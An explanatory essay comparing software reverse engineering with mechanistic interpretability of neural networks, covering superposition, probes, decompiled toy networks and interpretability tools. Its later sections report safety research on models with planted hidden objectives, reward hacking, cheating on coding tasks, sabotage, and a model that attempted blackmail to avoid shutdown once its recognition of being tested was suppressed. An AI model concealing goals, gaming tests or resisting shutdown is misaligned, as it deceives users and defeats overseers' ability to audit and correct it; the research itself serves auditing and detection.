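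If a change to the seL4 kernel breaks one of its invariants, the proof fails and the developers find out before the kernel reaches a user. Updating the proof can take a lot of work. A new system call that combined several existing ones took a day to write and less than a week to prove, but adding interrupts and a new way of managing memory took 1.5 to 2 person-years of extra proof work.

These cases support Belrose in one important respect. Engineers keep huge systems working through changes that no single person fully understands, and most of those changes work as intended. Fine-tuning a network is also far easier than editing Equation Editor's instructions by hand. If people had to understand a system completely before relying on it, they would have to give up nearly all modern software.

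But the engineers' success depends on seeing failures and surviving them, and fine-tuning on the failures they see can leave others uncorrected, as the two-weight junk filter shows. The accountant's message did not contain the word "lottery", so the gradient for w₁ was zero. Retraining the filter on any number of such messages would leave w₁ unchanged, however badly the filter treated messages about lotteries. In a large network the same weights do many jobs, so training on one kind of message will usually change how the network handles others. Someone would still have to test those other messages to learn whether it handles them better or worse.

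## In what ways is a trained neural network like a compiled program, and where does the comparison fail?

In June 2022, Chris Olah published *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, an informal note that matches the parts of a running program with the parts of a neural network. He thought the analogy was deep enough to give researchers some guidance, because questions that seem vague about networks often become clear when asked about ordinary programs.

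### Olah's comparison, row by row

Olah compared a network's weights to a program's binary. Both are files of numbers that do nothing until something runs them. An instruction specifies how one value in a program changes another, and a weight specifies how strongly one number in a network affects another.

This gave Olah a reason to read weights. Nobody can learn what the email filter does by trying every possible message, but the 27 instructions of `is_junk` describe what it does with every one of them. A network's weights are also a finite description of its behaviour on every input, even if there are hundreds of billions of them. Olah added that people often eventually understand very large binaries, such as compiled operating systems. The software record is less encouraging, since volunteers took years to decompile even small games.

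The network's architecture corresponds to the processor. The architecture is the fixed plan of the calculation, including the number of layers and how they connect. According to the processor's manual, the byte b8 means "put the following number in `eax`". Similarly, the architecture determines which number a given weight multiplies.

Activations correspond to the program's memory. They are the numbers a network computes, layer by layer, between input and output. They change with each input while the weights stay the same, just as a program's memory changes while its binary doesn't.

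Olah's last row matches a program's variables with neurons or "feature directions". A neuron is one of the numbers in a layer, and a feature is a meaningful property of the input, such as being written in Arabic script. He thought finding features was arguably the central task. Memory is a long row of bytes until someone works out which bytes belong together and what each group means. In `is_junk`, for example, the first four bytes of the address book hold the number of entries. Olah expected a program written as one giant function to be hard to understand, but he found the idea of memory that nobody could divide into meaningful variables "terrifying".

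### One value, many neurons

A program usually keeps a value in one place. The email filter reads the number of entries with the instruction `cmp ebx, [r12]`, so an analyst who finds the address in `r12` can watch the value, change it, or look for other instructions that use it.

Some neurons work like parts of a compiled program. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah described an image-recognition network with one neuron for car windows and another for wheels. The weights connect both to a car-detecting neuron, which responds to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom.

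Many other neurons have no single meaning. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a small language model with 512 neurons in the layer that interested them. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. To find better units, they trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to write the layer's activations x as a sum:

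x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here b is constant, each direction d is a list of 512 numbers, and each f measures how strongly the corresponding feature is present. For any piece of text, nearly all f values are zero.

One direction represented Arabic script, which made up only 0.13 percent of the training text but 81 percent of the places where the direction was active. The direction drew noticeably on 27 neurons. The neuron that matched it best responded to a mixture of foreign languages, so anyone who inspected the neurons one by one would have missed it.

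Once researchers have found a direction, they can use it much like a variable. When Bricken and colleagues subtracted the Arabic feature from the activations, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. But a direction is harder to find than a variable. An analyst can read the address of the filter's counter from a single instruction, while Bricken and colleagues had to train an autoencoder on 8 billion samples of activations to find their features.

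### Three features in two numbers

A common explanation for why networks spread features out is superposition, which means that a network represents more features than it has numbers to store them in. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that this happens in very small networks. Each network had to compress a list of features x into a shorter list h and then recover the original:

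h = Wx, and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

W contains the weights, b contains constants (zero in the example below), and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

Suppose an email can have three features: it mentions a lottery, it is in Portuguese, or it contains an invoice. The network can store only two numbers. If the features are equally important and equally rare, the best solution is to point them in three directions that form an equilateral triangle:

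- lottery: (1, 0)
- Portuguese: (−½, √3/2)
- invoice: (−½, −√3/2)

To store a message, the network adds up the directions of the features in that message. To read a feature back, it multiplies each of the two stored numbers by the matching number in that feature's direction and adds the results. A message that only mentions a lottery is stored as (1, 0). The three readings are 1, −½ and −½, which ReLU turns into the correct values, 1, 0 and 0.

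The network stores a Portuguese message about a lottery as (½, √3/2). The readings are ½, ½ and 0, so the network recovers the right features at half strength. If a message has all three features, the directions cancel out to (0, 0), which is also how the network stores a message with none of them.

These errors are called interference, and they matter little if the features are rare. If each of the three features independently appears in 1 percent of messages, two or more appear together in only about 0.03 percent. A network that gave two features a number each and ignored the third would be wrong about the third in 1 percent of messages. If each feature appeared in half of all messages, two or more would appear together half the time, and sharing would lose its advantage. Elhage and colleagues found this pattern in their trained networks, which represented only as many features as they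 had numbers when features were common, but fitted as many as five into two dimensions, arranged as a pentagon, when features were rare. They were unsure how much of this applies to real networks.

Programmers also pack values together, for example by storing eight yes-or-no settings in one byte. But each setting has its own bit, so the program can recover every combination exactly. In the triangle, neither stored number has a meaning of its own. A first number of −½ could mean that the message is in Portuguese or that it contains an invoice.

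### Nobody wrote the program

A compiler starts from source code, but training turns a goal directly into weights. Olah pointed out in his talk that nothing like source code exists in between.

This difference supports Byrnes. An analyst who opens an ordinary binary knows that a description people can understand is possible, because somebody wrote one. For networks, the existence of such a description is still an assumption, which *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes as the belief that guides mechanistic interpretability.

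It is also harder to check an explanation of a neural network than one of a compiled program. People who build decompilers can compile a known program and compare the decompiler's output with the original source. Sun and Toneva (2026) write in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that researchers have no precise notion of what makes an interpretation valid. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports experiments in which several different parts of a network could each reproduce the same behaviour, and several explanations could fit the same part. The paper mentions the practical option of accepting any explanation that lets people predict or control the network. That standard would also be enough for many of the questions analysts ask about binaries.

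The training data can partly make up for the missing source code. Tenstorrent's *Andrej Karpathy on Building the Software 2.0 Stack*, a summary of a talk by the AI researcher, describes developers who spend much of their time curating datasets, which "indirectly influence the code". Someone who knows that the data include Arabic can guess that the network has a feature for it. But unlike source code, the data don't show how the network detects Arabic.

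Analysts also can't rely on programmers' habits as they do with compiled software, because no programmer decided how a network should do its task. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that networks and people often solve problems differently. It mentions a model one-hundredth the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, that beats people at predicting the next fragment of text.

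In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) studied a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello from a list of earlier moves. Other researchers had trained it without ever showing it a board. A programmer would probably write code that first updates the board and then works out the legal moves. The network did keep track of the board, but late in the game its activations often contained the right moves before they contained the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggested that the network also uses simpler methods when few squares are empty.

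However, separate training runs seem to produce some of the same features. Bricken and colleagues trained a second model on the same data from a different random start and found a very similar Arabic feature, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two models' versions. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and found that they had learned similar features of the board. An analyst might therefore expect certain features in a network, much as a malware analyst expects the constants of MD5. But the models in each comparison learned from the same kind of data, so these results don't show how similar the features would be in networks trained on different kinds of data.

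Most networks also have no author trying to confuse the reader, which makes them easier to analyse than malware in this respect and supports Belrose's view. Somebody could still plant a behaviour, and theoretical results show that some planted behaviours can go undetected when the weights are inspected.

### How does the network represent its input?

In notes on the subject, Nanda describes a "big disanalogy" between networks and software in how analysts find representations. Software mostly stores its inputs in standard formats. An image file lists its width and height, and `strstr` expects text with a fixed code for each character. An analyst can therefore start from a format she knows and follow the data through the program.

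A language model also has known formats at both ends. Text goes in as numbered word fragments, and a probability for each possible next fragment comes out. But training determines the formats in between, and nobody has documented them. In some layers, even the individual numbers are arbitrary. If W₁ produces the activations and W₂ uses them, someone could multiply the activations by any invertible matrix M and undo the change in the next step:

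(W₂M⁻¹)(MW₁) = W₂W₁.

Two neural networks can behave identically even if all their weights differ. A compiler causes a similar problem when it uses `r13` instead of `r12`, but the analyst then only has to keep track of one renamed register.

Finding all the features wouldn't be enough either, because superposition also affects the connections between them. In the triangle, a message that mentions a lottery lowers the reading for Portuguese by ½. This is only a side effect of storing three features in two numbers, though it looks like a rule that lottery messages are less likely to be in Portuguese. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls such connections interference weights and describes them as essentially noise. Olah and his coauthors think these weights may be the main obstacle to understanding a network as a whole instead of one input at a time. Testing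 every connection in a large model is impractical, since ten million features could have 10¹⁴ connections between them.

Their note is very preliminary, and they have less demanding ways to tell the two kinds of connection apart that might work. They lean towards thinking safety researchers can ignore interference weights when they study what a model has learned to do. But interference weights do affect the output, and they may be one reason why small, carefully chosen changes to an input can fool a network. So anyone who wants to show that no input triggers a bad behaviour can't leave them out. On representations, then, the comparison with software supports Byrnes's view.

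### Complete data without the right concepts

Engineers understand the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I computer, down to its individual transistors. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) used it to test whether common methods from neuroscience would explain a system given perfect data. Others had already photographed the chip, worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected, and built a simulator that showed the state of every transistor and wire. Jonas and Kording could therefore read and change everything in the simulated chip, the same kind of access that Belrose emphasizes for neural networks.

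"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment on a simulated chip running three video games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The researchers disabled one transistor at a time, as a neuroscientist might study the effects of damage to a small part of the brain. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games from starting, and disabling any one of another 186 stopped only one game. These results don't show that the chip has "Donkey Kong transistors". The transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add two binary digits, and a game fails if it needs the disabled transistor's job while starting up.

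Other methods were misleading in similar ways. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although none of them had a direct role in setting it. A statistical summary of all the activity did recover some real signals, including the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. But Jonas and Kording learned little from these signals about how the processor works.

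"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", which tested neuroscience methods on a simulated chip, concluded that better theories would have helped, because researchers who knew that processors contain adders (circuits that add numbers) could have looked for them. Reverse engineers already have this kind of knowledge about software. A decompiler looks for functions and loops because its developers know that compilers produce them.

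The experiment supports Byrnes, because it shows that people can have complete access to a system and still not understand it. It is weaker evidence that they could not come to understand it. Jonas and Kording applied standard methods to a chip that was only starting games, and they thought they would have learned more by controlling exactly which code it ran. An engineer with the right concepts can also understand the chip from the same wiring diagram.

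The Othello network shows how much the right concept can help. Researchers had tried to read the board from the network's activations with a linear probe, a formula that multiplies each activation by a fixed number and adds the results. The probe classified each square as black, white or empty and was right about 75 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for guessing the most likely colour. Nanda and colleagues instead trained their probe to tell whether a piece belonged to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent, and accuracy rose to as much as 99.6 percent.

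Both probes used the same network, which had evidently recorded the board from the current player's point of view. With the new directions, Nanda and colleagues could flip a piece on the network's internal board by adding a list of numbers to its activations. The network then predicted moves for the altered board with an average of 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the edit. This case supports Belrose, because complete access was very useful once somebody had the right idea.

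### What a debugger can already do

Networks are easier to work with than binaries in some ways. Nearly all of a network's arithmetic is multiplication and addition, with simple functions such as ReLU in between, whereas an x86 processor has hundreds of instructions. Nobody has to disassemble a network, separate its code from its data or work out where a jump leads. This makes a network easier to access, as Belrose's side would expect, but not much easier to understand. The 6502 was built from just one type of transistor, and that didn't help Jonas and Kording explain it.

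Researchers can also record every activation in a network, change any of them and let the calculation continue. This is only a limited advantage over analysing compiled software, because a debugger gives an analyst much the same control over a program's memory, and some debuggers can record a run and replay it exactly.

Such experiments are still easier to run on a network. Its output normally depends only on the weights, the input and any random numbers used to choose words, while a program's output may also depend on the time or a remote server. Malware may also behave differently when it detects a debugger. Changing a single address can crash a program, but a small change to an activation usually changes a network's output only slightly. These differences make it practical to automate huge numbers of experiments on networks.

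Most interpretability methods depend on recordings of a network as it runs, so mechanistic interpretability relies heavily on what software engineers call dynamic analysis. A recording only shows what happened on the inputs that somebody tried. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes an unusual alternative, in which a language model gets another network's weights as text and can't run the network. The paper calls this "closer to reading a program than to observing a computation".

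Gradients are the one advantage with no close equivalent in a debugger. Besides guiding changes to the weights, a gradient can measure how much a small change to any part of the input, or to any activation, would affect the output. An analyst can trace which bytes of a message reach a particular instruction, but this doesn't measure how strongly each byte influences the result. A gradient wouldn't help much with `is_junk` anyway, because the function returns either 0 or 1 and most small changes have no effect. Gradients help analysts find the parts of a network that matter for a specific question, which supports Belrose's side.

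However, a gradient describes only what happens close to one input. Olah made this point about saliency maps, which often use gradients to highlight the most influential parts of an input. The triangle network shows the problem. If a message mentions a lottery and has no invoice, the reading for Portuguese is

ReLU(p − ½),

where p is how much of the message is in Portuguese. At p = 0, the gradient is zero, so a saliency map would suggest that p has no influence on this reading. But if p rises to 1, the reading rises to ½.

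*Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) reports that gradient-based explanations also become less accurate when inputs differ from the training data, and that attackers can manipulate the explanations. They are therefore least reliable for unusual inputs, like the video with 65,536 slices that exposed the bug in FFmpeg.

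## How far has reverse engineering of neural networks got, by the standards used for software?

An attempt to reverse engineer a program can be judged by whether the recovered description matches what the program does, how much of the program it covers, how much work it took, and whether it would have exposed something an author had hidden. The same criteria apply to neural networks, and they are easiest to assess for networks small enough to check completely.

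### Adding on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with one layer and 512 neurons. It added numbers as if on a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. At first it memorised those pairs and did badly on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all of the others right, so it must have found a general method.

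The network turns each number into an angle. For a number a, the angle is wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number, and the network stores the cosine and sine of that angle. It then combines the two numbers with an identity from school trigonometry,

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb),

and a similar one for the sine. A full turn around a circle ends where it began, so sums above 112 wrap around automatically. Finally, the network gives every possible answer c the score

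cos(w(a + b − c)),

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

With a single value of k, the right answer would score only slightly higher than some wrong ones. If k is 14, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer, because 14 × 8 is 112, almost a full turn of 113. The network therefore adds up scores for five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the answer off by 8 would score 1.4.

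A programmer would have written `(a + b) % 113`, so knowing how programmers think would not have helped anyone guess this method. Nanda and colleagues found it by noticing periodic patterns in the weights and activations.

They tested their description by putting it into the network. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula based on a single k accounted for over 85 percent of the neuron's variation. Replacing all 433 with their formulas left accuracy unchanged and raised error by only 3 percent. Removing any of the five values of k from the output seriously harmed the network's performance, but removing any other value did not.

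Replacing the whole output with a weighted sum of the five cosines reduced the error from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. This is good evidence that the cosines account for the network's correct answers, but a description that performs better than the original isn't an exact copy. When a language model silently fixes a bug while decompiling a program, analysts count that as a mistake. The formulas also leave out 79 neurons and about 5 percent of the variation in the output. That hardly matters here, because anyone can run the network on all 12,769 pairs and check the answers. In a large network, the unexplained remainder might contain the behaviour an analyst was looking for.

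Nanda and colleagues wrote that the analysis took a lot of manual work, and researchers were still studying the same task years later. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that different training settings had produced different circuits for the same sum, and argues that these circuits share one abstract algorithm. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains why training reliably arrives at the waves. Software analysts seldom need to ask that kind of question because they already know how compilers work.

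### Networks with a known program

A trained network has no source code to check an explanation against. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) gets around this with a compiler that produces transformers. A programmer writes in RASP, a small language designed around the operations a transformer can perform, and the compiler translates the program into weights. One example program calculates what share of the letters so far are "x", so for the text "xacx" it should output 1, ½, ⅓ and ½. The compiled network stores 14 numbers at each position. Twelve represent the input, one records whether the current letter is an "x", and one holds the running share.

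Tracr compiles known programs into transformer weights, so researchers have a correct answer to test their tools against. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, used it to make a large set of programs and matching weights, then trained a decompiler on them. The decompiler recovered the exact program more than 30 percent of the time, and over 70 percent of its programs behaved like the original.

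Those rates are similar to the best rates for decompiling C functions, but the task is much easier than reading a trained network, because Tracr stores every variable separately while training often stores features in superposition. Lindner and colleagues made some of their networks more realistic by compressing the same variables into fewer numbers, and the less important features began to overlap.

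Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, recovered Python code from networks that had learned simple tasks through training, such as adding the last three numbers in a list. Each network read the list one item at a time and kept a few numbers, called its state, as memory. The researchers looked for the smallest network that did each task perfectly, and their tool, MIPS, then converted that network into Python automatically.

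MIPS first rewrites the weights in a simpler form that behaves the same. It then looks for a pattern in the states. For example, if a state only takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, the gaps are all multiples of 1.5, so MIPS can relabel the values as the whole numbers 1, 2, 4 and 5. Finally, it searches for a short formula that turns each state and input into the next state.

One network had learned to add binary numbers. Its states formed four tight clusters, which encoded two bits, the current digit of the answer and the carry. The program recovered from the network adds digit by digit and carries the one. Michaud and colleagues then used a program verifier to prove that this program correctly adds binary numbers of any length.

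A proof like that supports a claim that something is absent, which is rare in work on neural networks. But it covers the Python code, not the network. The benchmark used lists of 10 or 20 items, and a network that calculates with inexact numbers could still make errors on a much longer list.

MIPS solved 32 of the 62 tasks. The team had dropped every task that its networks failed to learn perfectly, which probably raised that rate. MIPS failed when a network stored information as a continuous quantity instead of in separate steps, as in tasks that required finding the digit that had appeared most often so far. GPT-4 Turbo, which was given only examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30 tasks, but MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo didn't.

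Even a correct program can be hard to read. MIPS produced two correct programs for the sum of the last five numbers, one with its simplification step and one without. The unsimplified code starts with `a = 198` and `d = 483` and keeps adding and subtracting large constants. The simplified code stores five numbers and adds them up, so a reader can see how it works.

### Training networks to be readable

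Connor Leahy's rule of thumb was that people secure complex things by restricting how they build them. Researchers at OpenAI tried a similar approach to make neural networks easier to understand. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with most of their weights forced to zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others.

The OpenAI team gave these models simple tasks. For each task, it removed as much of the network as it could without spoiling the result, and counted what was left. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text about equally well. When the team instead deleted only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed. An analyst who thinks she has found a program's licence check can test her idea in the same two ways.

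*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers have a meaning that people can state and test, which wasn't true of ordinary models. These weights are closer than those in ordinary models to the instructions in a binary, which an analyst can look up one at a time.

Sparse models need far more computing power than ordinary ones to reach the same ability, so companies have little reason to use them in products. OpenAI's team therefore also trained sparse models alongside existing ordinary ones, with "bridges" that translate the activations of one into those of the other. An analyst could then study the sparse model to learn about the ordinary one, but her conclusions would depend on the accuracy of the translation.

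### What can people read in a large language model?

Nobody has a description of a large language model that could replace the model, as matching C code can replace a game's binary. The nearest equivalent is to pass a model's activations through a sparse autoencoder, which keeps only the features it has found, and then let the model continue from the result. OpenAI did this with GPT-4 in 2024, using an autoencoder with 16 million features, and the model's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* lists such errors among the field's unsolved problems, along with the lack of dependable ways to check an explanation.

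In March 2025, Anthropic published a method called circuit tracing, which explains one answer at a time. It replaces neurons with labelled features and draws a graph of which features influenced which. When Anthropic's researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed features for Texas leading to the answer, Austin. They then replaced the Texas features with ones for California, and the model answered Sacramento.

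Anthropic said that circuit tracing gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts its researchers tried. Even for short prompts, the resulting graphs captured only a fraction of the calculation, and a person needed a few hours to understand one graph. The researchers chose the prompts, so this does not mean they understood a quarter of what the model does.

Anthropic's next large project, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), gives up detail for speed. Its method, the Jacobian lens, converts the activations at any point in a model into a ranked list of words. The researchers first calculate, for each layer, how small changes to its activations affect the model's final activations, and average the result over a thousand texts:

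J = average of ∂(final activations) / ∂(this layer's activations).

To read an activation, researchers multiply it by J and apply the model's usual last step, which scores every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation would tend to make the model write, now or later.

The lists can include words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. In an example from Anthropic's research summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and the lens showed "spider" partway through the calculation. When they replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. According to the summary, Neel Nanda independently replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights.

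The lens can read less than a tenth of the model's activity, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers. It can only name concepts that the model's vocabulary covers with a single token. When the researchers removed the activity the lens can read, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but it lost almost all of its ability to reason in several steps.

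In another experiment, the researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. The model evidently had another way to use what it knew about the language, which the lens didn't show.

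### Looking for a planted objective

To test whether an audit can expose hidden behaviour, researchers need a model whose hidden behaviour they already know, and Anthropic trained one in 2025. The model learned that reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, give higher scores to answers with odd features, such as chocolate in recipes or advice to drink bottled water. It was trained to write answers that would score well in this way without telling the user.

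*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) recounts an earlier auditing game in which four human teams investigated a model. The game compared what people could find with access to the model's internals and what they could find by talking to it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a copy of the model so that others could test their own methods.

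Anthropic later gave the same challenge to a language model with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that it uncovered the hidden goal. In one run, it worked much as human analysts do on binaries, using interpretability to form the guess that the audited model recommended bottled water too often and then questioning that model to confirm it.

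The Jacobian lens also picked up signs of the planted objective. The word "reward" or "bias" appeared near the top of the model's lists even for questions such as what 17 times 23 is. Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the objective. But the researchers already knew the objective and counted those two words. Most of the top words were ordinary ones such as "assistant" and "bot", so someone who didn't know the objective might have overlooked "reward" and "bias". In the Volkswagen case, too, searching for a known mechanism was much easier than searching for an unknown one.

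A second model had learned to cheat on programming tasks. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "secretly" when the model began to answer ordinary programming requests. It showed nothing suspicious on other topics, so an auditor who had tried only those would have missed the problem.

*AuditBench* (2026) compared auditing tools more broadly, using 56 models that each had one of 14 planted behaviours. A language model tried to identify each model's behaviour using different sets of tools. It did best with tools that only send prompts to the audited model and examine its replies. Interpretability tools helped with models that had learned their behaviour from made-up documents, but these were also the easiest to audit.

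This result counts against the view that access to the weights already makes audits much more powerful, but it depends on what the researchers planted. Questioning a model works well if the behaviour eventually shows up in its replies. It would not expose anything like the xz backdoor, which could be triggered only with the private key.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the audit Anthropic uses before releasing a model. A person working with an automated agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The saboteurs hadn't been trained to conceal what they were doing, so the test gives little evidence about whether the audit would catch a model that hides its sabotage.

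### When a model recognises the test

Some of the strongest evidence for the value of access comes from an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that Anthropic had released. In a made-up scenario, the model works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. The usual statistics for random tests would suggest a rate below about 1.7 percent.

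However, the lens showed the words "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still processing the emails. Anthropic's researchers removed the directions for these and similar words and repeated the experiment. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71 percent to 3 percent, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, or 7 percent.

The model still refused most of the time, often on the grounds that blackmail was wrong, but its perfect record had partly depended on recognising the test. Talking to the model wouldn't have shown this nearly as clearly, because the researchers had to read its activations to see what to remove, and then edit those activations. The experiment therefore supports Belrose's view that full access gives people real advantages, even when they understand only a small part of a network.

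The same researchers did not claim that harmful planning was absent. They wrote that they don't believe all such planning must show up in the lens, and that a behaviour the model had practised enough might bypass the lens. Claude's Spanish shows that a harmless skill can do this.

### Several explanations, one network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* found that several explanations fitted the same network, but its experiments used networks small enough to list every candidate explanation.

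A network with two neurons shows why this matters. Suppose a is 1 if a message mentions a lottery, b is 1 if it mentions an invoice, and both are otherwise 0. The output is

ReLU(a + b) − 2 · ReLU(a + b − 1).

This gives 1 if exactly one of the words appears and 0 otherwise. One analyst might say that the network checks whether exactly one word is present, and another that it checks whether the total is odd. Both descriptions fit all four possible inputs.

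Now suppose someone gives the network counts as input, and a message mentions a lottery twice. The output is 2 − 2 = 0, so the first analyst is wrong and the second is right. With three mentions the output is 3 − 4 = −1, and both are wrong. Anyone can work this out by reading the formula of such a small network, but researchers studying a large one often have only the tests to go by.

People usually reply, rightly, that software also has many correct descriptions, since different source code can compile to the same binary. But those descriptions agree on every input, while competing explanations of a network may agree only on the inputs that somebody tried. Such explanations can still be good enough for a specific question about familiar inputs, but they are a poor basis for a claim about all inputs.

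### Google DeepMind changes its aim

In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped aiming for a full account of how networks work. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained that the team would instead choose problems connected to a concrete safety goal and measure its progress on test tasks. He cited earlier Anthropic work on a Claude Sonnet model's awareness of being tested, in which adding a direction to the activations had worked better than more complex methods. After interviewing Nanda, Robert Wiblin wrote that Nanda thought the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead and saw no path to deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking.

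This brings the team close to how software analysts usually work, since they rarely try to read a whole program. But analysts know that a whole program can be reverse engineered, because volunteers have done it for small games.

Some people disagreed with the change. One commenter on *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, the post that set out the new approach, argued that people can hardly ever predict how the most important discoveries will prove useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that researchers who study a network's internals must do extra work and still beat methods that ignore the internals, so the research that survives will be whatever scores well, whether or not it explains anything.

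AuditBench shows that this worry is realistic. If research were chosen by success rates on its 56 models, work on talking to models would continue and much of the work on examining their internals would stop. That would be reasonable if the aim were only to find behaviours like those planted in the 56 models. But no success rate can show that a model has no hidden trigger. Showing that will still require something like the proof about binary addition, for vastly larger networks.

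### Software and networks side by side

The table below compares some of the best results for software and neural networks. Reverse engineering of software began several decades earlier, and the volunteers who decompiled games picked ones they had some hope of finishing.

| Standard | Compiled software | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Does the description reproduce the behaviour? | Exactly, for several whole games, as matching bytes confirm | Perfectly on the test data for 32 small trained networks, and closely for modular addition; no large language model has a description that could replace it |
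| How much does it cover? | Every function of some small games; in large programs, usually only the parts that matter to a question | 433 of 512 neurons in the addition network; in Claude, under a tenth of the activity for the Jacobian lens |
| What did it cost? | About two years or more of volunteers' spare time for a game; minutes for a language model to explain a program of 26 functions | Heavy manual work for one kind of sum; a few hours per short prompt for circuit tracing; little work per prompt for the lens, but also much less detail |
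| Does it reveal hidden behaviour? | Yes, for Volkswagen's test detector and the xz backdoor, but not for the encrypted part of Gauss | Yes, for several planted behaviours, although questioning the model often worked better; no method can yet rule out others in a large model |
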